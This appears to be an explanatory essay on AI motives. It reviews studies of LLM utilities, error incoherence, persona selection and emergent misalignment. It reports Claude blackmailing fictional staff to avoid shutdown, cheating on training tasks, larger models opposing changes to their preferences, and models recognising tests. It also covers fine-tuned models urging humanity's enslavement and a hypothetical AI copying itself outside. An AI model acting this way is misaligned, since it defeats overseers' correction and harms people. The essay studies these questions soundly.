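In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply only with the letter of the one it preferred. They always presented the pair in both orders, and in most experiments asked each question ten times.

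They then tried to explain the answers with a utility function. Their statistical model gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number, because a language model does not always answer in the same way. If outcome *x* has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the predicted chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. For example, suppose the kayak has a mean utility of 0.4, a horse has a mean of 1.0, and both have a variance of 0.18. The difference of 0.6 divided by √0.36 is 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose the horse about 84 per cent of the time.

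This partly answers Shah's objection. Any behaviour can be explained by some utility function if there are no limits on which one to choose, but Mazeika and colleagues fixed the 500 outcomes in advance and tested the fitted utilities on choices they had not used for fitting. A model that answered at random would fail this test. The fit improved steadily as models became larger.

Circular preferences were also rarer in larger models. A model that chose at random between each pair of outcomes would have circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. For the largest models, the probability was below 1 per cent.

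The researchers also checked for two features of an ideal agent. First, its rating of a gamble should match the gamble's expected utility. Larger models came closer to this, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of an election. Second, it should value some situations as means to others. In 20 small scenarios, such as one in which hard work makes a promotion more likely, larger models increasingly rated the earlier situations as means to the later ones. This pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

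### What the models preferred

The study gives less support to the idea that a model always chooses the option with the highest utility. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting in a museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little more than 60 per cent of the time, whereas a maximiser would always name it.

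The results on instrumental goals are also mixed. Larger models were more strongly opposed to future changes in their own preferences, which resembles Bostrom's prediction that an agent will try to keep its final goals. But the researchers say their results do not indicate that present models actively resist such changes. Models moderately preferred outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, and this didn't change with size. Unlike the coffee robot, larger models generally disliked outcomes that gave an AI power by force, though there were exceptions.

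GPT-4o also values future rewards differently from an ideal agent. The researchers offered it a choice between $1,000 immediately and another amount after 1 to 60 months. Its answers fitted a *hyperbolic* curve, on which a reward's value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Hyperbolic curves fitted larger models better, and people tend to discount the future in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise that such models give considerable weight to the distant future, but hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent change its mind just because time has passed.

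Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $100 now to $150 in a month, which is worth only $75 to it. Asked a year in advance, it prefers the $150, because 150/14 is more than 100/13. If it applies the same rule again a year later, it will abandon its plan and take the $100. Someone could charge it a small fee to switch to the later reward and another to switch back. An agent that discounted by the same percentage every month would not change its preference in this way. On this point, the larger models seem to have moved closer to people and further from the ideal maximiser.

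The researchers compared different numbers of deaths prevented or lives improved to calculate how much of one thing a model would trade for another. They report that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also report that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, which they describe as a degree of selfishness.

"Selfishness" overstates what the answers show, because GPT-4o only chose letters in a questionnaire and took nothing for itself. The calculation also uses fitted curves of the form *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, where *N* is the quantity. On such a curve, going from 1 to 10 lives adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. Each extra life therefore adds less than the one before, whereas a paperclip maximiser would value the hundredth paperclip as much as the first.

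### Doubts about the method

Mazeika and colleagues collected stated preferences, and people's stated preferences often differ from what they do. Someone can consistently rank 500 outcomes, from world peace to owning a kayak, without doing anything to bring them about. The museum question comes closer to a decision, but the model still only had to write an answer.

Forcing a choice also makes it hard to tell indifference from a habit of picking the first option. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, though it consistently preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. The researchers think "always A" expresses indifference when the model isn't allowed to say so, and they treat such answers as a 50:50 split. In support, they show that utility functions fit much better when the answers are averaged over both orders. But averaging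 would also improve the fit if a habit of writing "A" decided the answer when the model's preferences were weak.

The preferences do not seem to depend on how the questions are worded. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave similar rankings when the questions were asked in seven languages, contained spelling mistakes, used different labels, or appeared in the middle of long software logs.

A utility function that fits GPT-4o's answers may describe the assistant persona, the character that GPT-4o normally presents, and not a goal that it would pursue in every role. The researchers told another model, Llama 3.3, that it was a particular American politician and asked it the same kind of question. Its answers as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its answers as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its answers as Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce quite different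 preferences depending on which character it plays.

The preferences are also easy to change. The researchers used about 10,000 questions to train a small Llama model to answer like a simulated assembly of American citizens, and the change carried over to new scenarios. An agent like Bostrom's would try to prevent such a change. A language model has no opportunity to do so while a developer is adjusting it, so the result doesn't show what a more capable agent would do if it had the opportunity.

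The correlation between different models' utilities also rose with model size. The researchers suspect that this is because developers train the models on much of the same text. The growing similarity suggests that the goals of real systems are far from random, whereas Tarsney's results about power assumed random goals. It doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible minds.

### Systematic and scattered errors

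A model that answers a questionnaire consistently may still work inconsistently on a long task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how models fail. A capable agent with the wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time, because it keeps pursuing that goal, whereas a "hot mess" fails in different ways that don't further any particular goal. The paper came out of a research programme at Anthropic, and one of its researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, had argued in 2023 that more intelligent beings tend to be less coherent.

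Statisticians distinguish these failures by splitting error into *bias* and *variance*. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too high has only bias, while one whose readings are right on average but vary between weighings has only variance. Hägele and colleagues define a model's *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

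Suppose, for illustration, that a model tries to repair a program many times and that two automatic tests check each attempt. It fails the first test in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 30 per cent. With a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0, the squared error averages out as follows:

| | First test | Second test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error (share of attempts that fail) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
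| Bias (that share squared) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Variance (the rest) | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The error of 0.20 consists of 0.05 bias and 0.15 variance, so the model's incoherence is 0.15/0.20, or 75 per cent. If the model had failed the same fifth of a larger set of tests every time, the error would still be 0.20, but the incoherence would be zero.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of an open model called Qwen3. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about AI safety, such as whether they wanted to survive. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They used a different formula for multiple-choice questions, but tried three ways of splitting the error and found the same overall pattern with each.

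The clearest finding is that errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, even if harder questions take longer and produce more scattered answers. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate on average. By contrast, telling models to reason for longer usually reduced incoherence slightly.

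The effect of size was less clear. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but stayed as incoherent or became more so on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

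Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. In the software example, averaging three attempts would cut the variance from 0.15 to 0.05, and the incoherent share of the error would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. Tests of o4-mini on science questions confirmed this effect. But an agent that acts in the world usually can't do this. For example, it can't send three versions of an email and average the results.

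### The dispute over the hot mess study

In an online summary, Hägele and colleagues contrast their results with the paperclip maximiser. They suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, and imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Like the image of an obsessed maximiser, this example gives the AI a human trait. They measured how much a model's answers varied, so we can't tell from their results whether anything like distraction caused the variation.

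*Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, objects that in most of the experiments on model size, incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. It also argues that the measure of incoherence has little to do with whether a system is dangerous. By this measure, a broken program that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent, and a system that makes very little error of any kind can still be highly incoherent.

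A calculation supports the second complaint. Suppose an AI completes a task in 99 per cent of attempts and copies itself to an outside computer in the other 1 per cent. Its total error is 0.01, its bias is 0.01², or 0.0001, and the remaining 0.0099 is variance. Its errors therefore count as 99 per cent incoherent, although they all have the same result. If it copied itself every time it was given a particular task, the failure would correctly count as bias, but only if the researchers had included that task.

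One of the study's researchers replied that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome. This is true if the AI reliably deceives people during the test, but a deceptive AI that behaves well throughout the test would not show up as bias, because it would make no errors to classify.

The researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. One wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, because they had not studied how many errors models make or whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. They revised their online summary to say that the relationship between intelligence and incoherence is inconsistent, but maintained that the finding about longer tasks is very robust.

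They also defended their general approach. One of them expects measured trends in different kinds of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because trends in small models have often continued in much larger ones. The post's author thinks experiments with small models provide almost no evidence about superintelligence. Both accept that AI companies are working hard to make models reliable over long tasks. The researcher argues that this work reduces the total number of errors, but that nobody is deliberately making the remaining ones more or less systematic.

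Another limit of the study matters more for the paperclip story. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts: the difference between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the difference between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, since people want correct answers to science questions. They worry that where people specify the wrong goal, the second part would come to dominate as models improve, because the other errors would shrink.

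So their results bear on the squiggle maximiser, whose strange goal arises inside the system without anyone training for it. They make a consistent goal of that kind somewhat less likely, but only to the extent that the trends continue. They give no reassurance about cases where programmers mistakenly give a system the wrong goal, as in Bostrom's second passage, and a more capable system would pursue that goal more reliably.

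### From present models to more capable ones

The two studies tested models on very different tasks, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict on whether larger models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues asked for a single letter, while Hägele and colleagues found that responses varied most after long reasoning or many actions. A model could easily have a consistent ranking and fail to act on it consistently, just as a person might always rank health above cake when asked but still sometimes eat the cake.

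Together, these results support some parts of the picture of an ideal agent more than others. Larger models have more orderly preferences, and they value some things as means to others. But they don't always choose what they rate highest, and greater size hasn't reliably made their mistakes on hard tasks more consistent. They also generally dislike coercive power, which is evidence against the idea that greater capability makes models ruthless.

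AI systems that make scattered errors may still act together. Hundreds of AI agents hacked the website Hugging Face in July 2026, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) reports that another AI agent had given them that goal. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how a test was scored.

Neither study can show what a far more capable system would do. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and none of them had a realistic chance of taking power. Cohen argued that an agent might leave its reward alone only because it couldn't yet tamper with it successfully, and a questionnaire about power would not detect this. A trend across existing models also may not continue in the next ones, particularly if developers start to train them differently.

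The maximiser picture and the hot mess theory make different predictions about how capable systems will fail on long tasks, and researchers can keep testing them. If these systems come to resemble maximisers with the wrong goals, their failures should become more alike as they become rarer. If the hot mess theory is right, the remaining failures will have little in common.

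## Language models that take their motives from human text

The inventors of the paperclip maximiser and the coffee robot gave each machine one goal and no past, and left the reader to work out how it would behave. Language models are closer to the exception that Yudkowsky allowed in 2001, an AI that had read internet archives. They learn from a vast amount of human writing before anyone trains them to be useful, so their apparent motives may be human in form. This is a serious challenge to the older examples, because a critic can accept that strange minds are possible and still question whether companies are building them.

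### From predicting text to playing a character

Developers make a chatbot in two stages. In *pre-training*, a network receives the beginning of a book, web page or computer program and predicts what comes next, and a training program adjusts it to predict better. Predicting well requires some grasp of the people in the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to represent what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know. After enough training, it can continue text in the voices of many real people, fictional characters and imaginary robots. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, call these voices *personas*.

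A network at this stage can already serve as a rough assistant. Given a transcript that ends just as a helpful assistant is about to answer a user, the network continues the text by writing the answer. One early method put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question to establish what kind of character was speaking.

In *post-training*, the developer adjusts the network to make the assistant's answers more helpful and accurate and less harmful. On Marks and colleagues' account, the network is still writing lines for a character, which they call the Assistant, much as a novelist would. A reader can reasonably call the character David ambitious without learning anything about the novelist's own ambitions. They therefore attribute beliefs and goals freely to the Assistant but are wary of attributing them to the network.

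### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters the network has already learned, and that character's traits largely explain the chatbot's behavior. Marks and colleagues say others had the idea before them.

Under this model, one can predict the effect of training on an answer by asking what sort of character would give that answer to the question. The training should make the Assistant more like that character. For example, a language model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38. Nothing about birds implies this, but someone who used those names would probably be living in the nineteenth century.

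Some of the evidence is behaviour that probably nobody trained on purpose. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains why humans crave sugar, it writes about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

In another example, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, and the model completed it by writing that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The network probably drew on stories about AI, in which a machine's secret goal is often to make paperclips. A model can talk like Bostrom's machine because its training text included descriptions of that machine, so such talk is poor evidence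 that training produces maximisers.

Language models also make mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these to the network, not the character, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because human-like behaviour then supports the theory while strange behaviour is attributed to the network's limits. They say that evidence against the theory would be text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, as if the novelist were hiding coded messages in the chemist's figures.

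### Amodei's criticism of abstract arguments

In January 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, used similar ideas in *The Adolescence of Technology* against the argument that powerful AI will inevitably seek power. In the version he criticises, developers train an AI on many tasks, power helps with nearly all of them, and the AI therefore learns to seek power everywhere. He thinks this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. He says he has learned from more than a decade of building AI systems how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong.

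He also objects to the argument's hidden assumption that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models inherit many human-like motivations from pre-training. Post-training can also teach a model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to work out every method from the goal alone. The coffee robot had to calculate whether to disable its off switch, but a robot that had learned to fetch coffee the way waiters do might never consider it.

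Amodei thinks training produces many strange behaviours, some of which will be persistent and destructive. A model might rebel because it was trained on so many stories in which AIs rebel, or conclude that it is in a video game and can win only by eliminating the other players. It might also seek power because of its personality, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than the mastermind's goals.

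This last possibility differs from instrumental convergence in a way that matters for safety. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, a power-hungry character would want power even when it served no further goal. Bostrom thought the word "drive" was misleading for the robot, but it would fit such a character.

In a passage quoted in a comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference. He says writers chose a machine with one goal because it is easier to explain, and that a machine with two goals, paperclips and staples, would be just as dangerous.

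A calculation supports him. Suppose an agent has a million kilograms of steel. Each kilogram of paperclips adds 1 to its utility, while *s* kilograms of staples add 100 × ln(*s*), so each further kilogram of staples is worth about 100/*s*. The agent therefore makes only 100 kilograms of staples and turns the remaining 999,900 kilograms of steel into paperclips, much as it would if it had never cared about staples.

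But the content of the goals does matter. If the second goal had been that people live well, the agent would have set something aside for them, and with a different formula it might have set aside a great deal. Motives copied from humans usually include some concern for others, so Amodei's point still holds if it is about the content of an AI's motives rather than their number.

In a post replying to Amodei, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that present models are psychologically complex, but regards the complexity as a way of coping with limitations. He expects it to disappear as the limitations do, leaving a system that effectively acts optimally. He says the same happens to people who become very advanced in some narrow field.

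People who master a field become more efficient at it, but their reasons for doing it need not get simpler. A chess grandmaster plays better than a beginner and may still play for money, for fame or to please her father. The orthogonality thesis gives no reason to expect greater capability to remove complicated motives. Mowshowitz's argument is incomplete without a further reason why the human-like parts of a model's character would be among its limitations.

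### Pope's argument about the space of minds

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Quintin Pope argued that Yudkowsky's picture of a vast space of possible minds is extremely misleading, because real training can reach only a small part of it.

Pope's argument uses the idea of *intrinsic dimension*, the number of quantities needed to locate something among the places it can be. Locating a point on a map takes two numbers, but locating a train on a single railway line takes only one, its distance along the track. Pope thinks the range of minds people can build is more like the railway line than the whole map. He cites a technique for training a network with about 30 million adjustable numbers that restricts the possible results to 40 dimensions or fewer. He admits that ordinary training restricts the results much less, but still expects their number of dimensions to be tiny compared with that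 of the full space.

Pope argues that few learning methods work well, and that the successful ones resemble the brain's, which he describes as mostly prediction with a little learning from reward. The available data is also limited, and most of it is human text. He concludes that developers can instil a goal more easily if there are many examples of people pursuing it. Yudkowsky had posed the problem of getting an AI to make a copy of a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world. Pope replies that nobody has ever raised a child to care only about copying strawberries, and that a machine would have no examples of people doing this to learn from, though it would have many of people being helpful.

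This adds the probabilities that the older picture lacked, and gives good reason to doubt that training would produce a mind chosen more or less at random. But a small region of possible minds isn't necessarily a safe one, since human text contains villains as well as helpers. Pope also wrote when developers used little reinforcement learning after pre-training. Marks and colleagues say that post-training grew substantially during 2025. As post-training increases, human text alone determines less of the result.

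### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model can easily move within that region. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by an answer containing a security flaw. The training data contained no opinions about humanity and no violent advice.

According to a press summary by Nature Asia, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80 per cent of the time, as the researchers had trained it to do. Unexpectedly, the retrained model also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0 per cent for the original. When asked for philosophical reflections, it answered that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment* and also found it in other models, including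 Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment that helps explain the result. It used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for a security course. The hostility largely disappeared, so writing flawed code was not enough to cause it. The same code can help a user who wants to study its flaws, but not one who is unaware of them.

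The hostile answers resemble what a reader would expect from a malicious person, not from a maximiser. Enslaving humanity wouldn't help anyone write insecure code, so the answers were not a means to the trained task. But about four in five answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, so it is too simple to say that the model turned evil.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They asked each retrained model 44 questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct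 advice did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

Reinforcement learning produced the effect too, even though the model received only a score for each answer and had no malicious text to copy. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that training drew on something already in the model. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

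### Evidence that a whole character changed

On the persona reading, the training examples were evidence about who was speaking. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's code is probably not a kind and honest helper, so the network shifted towards characters who would do this and took on their other traits too.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns called features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. Of 2.1 million features, they tested the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Marks and colleagues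 point out that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models also referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Later studies found similar patterns in other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of patterns that existed before the harmful training and were common to four unrelated kinds of training data. Blocking these patterns during training reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to 0.0, and adding them to an untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4 per cent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

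These interventions are stronger evidence than the models' answers alone, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. Names such as "toxic persona" are less certain, because they are human labels for patterns of activity that could influence behaviour without forming a complete character.

*Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a summary of an experiment that comes closer to showing a complete character. Researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that matched those of the good Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, though they had not trained it on those goals. The character's history explains this switch, and nothing else in the training seems to.

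### Rival explanations

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that training on harmful data switches the whole model to an evil persona. They retrained six models on up to four kinds of harmful data, in twelve combinations, and tested them with 822 questions. Before retraining, they measured how similarly each model represented the test questions and the training examples. Questions closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers after retraining, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This pattern did not appear when they instead instructed a model to play an evil character.

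The form of the data also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. Li and colleagues also tried to correct a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a pattern they had found in one trained on insecure code. The model became more misaligned, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single evil persona causes every case.

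These findings count against a complete and uniform change of character, but they don't exclude a partial one, because people's characters also show more in some situations than in others. A man who cheats at cards may be honest about his taxes. Distance also predicts *where* the harmful behaviour will spread, but it doesn't fully explain why wrong advice about cars should lead to bank robbery at all. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that misalignment is uneven and that a model's state before the training partly predicts it. Both results fit either account.

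A third group of researchers looks for the cause in the training process. They suggest, for instance, that a network may learn to be harmful in general more easily than it learns to be harmful only in code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that the question remains open, partly because researchers' training setups differ too much for the explanations to be compared directly.

This uncertainty matters in practice. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training but gave it tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers then told it to cheat whenever it could, explaining that this would help them understand the tasks. Amodei writes that this solved the problem. If Claude is acting out a persona, this result is expected,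 because a character who cheats on request is only following instructions. But *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites later experiments in which this kind of instruction hid misalignment from general tests, though it still appeared on questions that resembled the training data.

### The actor reply

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in 2025 that even if the persona reading is right about the character, that wouldn't give the system human motives, because predicting people doesn't require being like them. An actor can play a grieving father eight times a week without being sad. He needs to know how such a man would speak and move, but he himself may want the play to run longer or an early dinner. On this argument, a system could understand human emotions and character, as well as human values, without having them.

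Marks and colleagues consider whether the network itself might have motives apart from those of the characters it plays. In one view, the network is a *shoggoth*, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and might one day take it off. In the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In an intermediate view, a simple "router" chooses characters to serve a purpose that none of them has. For example, a network trained to keep users talking might switch to whichever persona held their attention, even if no persona wanted to keep them talking.

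The comparison with an actor is persuasive partly because actors have lives outside the theatre, so it needs an explanation of where the network would get a life of its own. Marks and colleagues think training is more likely to reuse characters the network has already learned than to create a new agent behind them, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. But they acknowledge that programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from a random starting point, without human examples. Training can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona, and longer post-training gives this more opportunity to happen.

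The present evidence doesn't decide between these views. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. Nothing in the output suggested an agent with its own plans. In another test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message. The user was about to toss a coin and would ask about a harmless dice problem if it landed heads, or for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In a wider set of such tests, the version without post-training typically gave each result about half the time. The Assistant's preferences had affected text it wasn't supposed to be writing. This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, or just that the character's traits affect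 everything the network writes.

A more decisive test would have a network play many characters in long tasks, including characters with opposing aims. If the persona view is right, the network's aims should change with the role, as the stated preferences of Mazeika and colleagues' model did when it played different politicians. If an actor with its own purposes is playing the characters, some aim should persist in every role, even where it makes the portrayal worse. Researchers could also block the features that represent known characters and see whether a harmful plan continues.

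Any such test has to account for models that recognise they are being tested. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised tests, and that one model became more misaligned when researchers altered its internal activity to make it treat a test as real. An actor might behave better when watched, but ordinary people do too, so this result also doesn't show which of them a model is more like.

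### Reading too much into present models

If chatbots have human-like characters, thinking about them in human terms can be useful, as Marks and colleagues recommend. But those characters also make Yudkowsky's warning about anthropomorphism harder to apply, because a convincing imitation of a motive looks the same as a real one.

Research on apes ran into a similar problem. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace led a project to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim, and at first believed Nim was forming sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he concluded that Nim had largely been imitating and responding to his teachers' signs. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare this period with recent research on AI *scheming*, the secret pursuit of goals that developers don't want. They warn against attributing human traits too readily, relying on striking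 anecdotes, and testing for scheming without a clear theory of what it is.

Amodei mentions a laboratory experiment in which Claude was told that it would be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Claude may have acted to keep itself running, or it may have continued the plot because the situation resembled a thriller. Researchers could test these explanations by varying the story. For example, they could remove the shutdown but keep the embarrassing secret used for blackmail, or make the shutdown a dull administrative matter. If Claude acted to keep itself running, it should resist the dull shutdown too.

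Amodei answers critics who call such experiments artificial by saying that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. The experiment in which Claude cheated used real training tasks. His answer is a good reason to take the behaviour seriously, since a blackmail letter does the same damage whatever caused it, but doesn't show which motive, if any, produced the letter.

### Denying traits that look unfamiliar

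The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word *anthropodenial* for the refusal to see human-like traits in animals that have them. People can make the same mistake about machines. According to Marks and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seems to get worse when it does. Someone who dismissed this because a program has no racing heart would miss a warning that it was about to play badly. Similarly, a model that wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9 may still be able to reason about numbers, just as people fooled by a visual illusion can still see.

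A system can also have a trait that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play a liar, or it might usually play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice is never asked. The system would still have deceived the user, but an investigator looking for a dishonest character wouldn't find one.

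## What the cases share and where they differ

Each of the five thought experiments takes one or two things to an extreme and keeps something else fixed.

| Case | Taken to an extreme | Held fixed | Conclusion about motives | Strength of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Skill at planning, and power over the world | One final goal that it can never finish | Great capability need not bring humane aims | Possible |
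| Outcome Pump | How strongly it selects among futures | The wish | Terrible results don't require malice, or any motive at all | Likely if selection is strong and the wish is open-ended |
| Chess and coffee robots | Ability to plan around obstacles | One harmless goal and no other concerns | An agent can protect itself and gather resources without fear or greed | Likely if resisting costs the goal less than it saves |
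| AIXI | Computing power | A reward that comes from outside, and the rule it acts by | It works for whatever the reward measures | Possible, but only in mathematics |
| Delusion box | Computing power, and control over its own observations | Each agent's utility function | Equally capable agents use the box or ignore it, depending on what gives them utility | Likely if the agent values a signal that it can alter |

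None of the five cases shows that real machines are likely to have such motives. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Omohundro all think the danger is real, but their argument for this also depends on claims about how engineers build AI systems and how hard it is to give them good goals.

The cases also differ in whether they involve extreme power to think, to act, or both. AIXI can think without limit, but it may be harmless if all it can do is press one of two buttons. Knowing what an agent would choose after unlimited thought therefore doesn't tell us what it could carry out. The Outcome Pump can't think, but it has enough power over events to blow up a building. The paperclip maximiser needs both kinds of power, because it has to work out how to turn the Earth into paperclips and then do it.

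In every case, the inventor chooses the agent's goal and works out how it would behave. Researchers who study language models have to reason in the opposite direction, observing what a model does and trying to infer what it is aiming at, if anything. They have found that larger models have more orderly preferences, that errors become more scattered on long tasks, and that many apparent motives resemble those of characters in human text. These findings are about real models, so they can support claims about what is likely, but none of those models was capable enough to do what the imagined agents do.

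### Exploratory engineering

Scientists have often studied machines that nobody could yet build. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that known physics would allow someone to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. The engineer Eric Drexler calls the study of such not-yet-buildable machines *exploratory engineering*. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, broaden his term slightly to defend the mathematical study of imaginary AI agents.

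They argue that engineers mostly check the safety of AI by testing a system or proving things about it, and both methods require a system that already exists. Studying a whole class of agents can give an earlier warning. They cite a precedent from 1973, when the computer scientist Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement problem of how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Other researchers then worked on solutions.

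Daniel Dewey's analysis of agents like AIXI, which nobody could build, similarly led him to suggest a better design. He showed that these agents would alter whatever part of their surroundings produced their rewards. For example, an agent that depended on human users for reward would try to replace them with a mechanism that rewarded it more reliably. Dewey proposed a *value learner* instead, which tries to satisfy preferences it doesn't know at first. Its designers have to tell it what counts as evidence about those preferences.

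Muehlhauser and Hibbard count only finite versions of AIXI as exploratory engineering, because no computer could run AIXI itself. They say the results they describe don't depend on infinite computation. This avoids one pitfall of unbounded analysis, but a finite agent can still be unrealistic, for example if the analysis assumes that the agent's surroundings can't modify its memory. They cite Orseau and Ring's result that, without this assumption, the simplest agent that acts partly by chance can in some situations outperform the most intelligent possible agent that doesn't.

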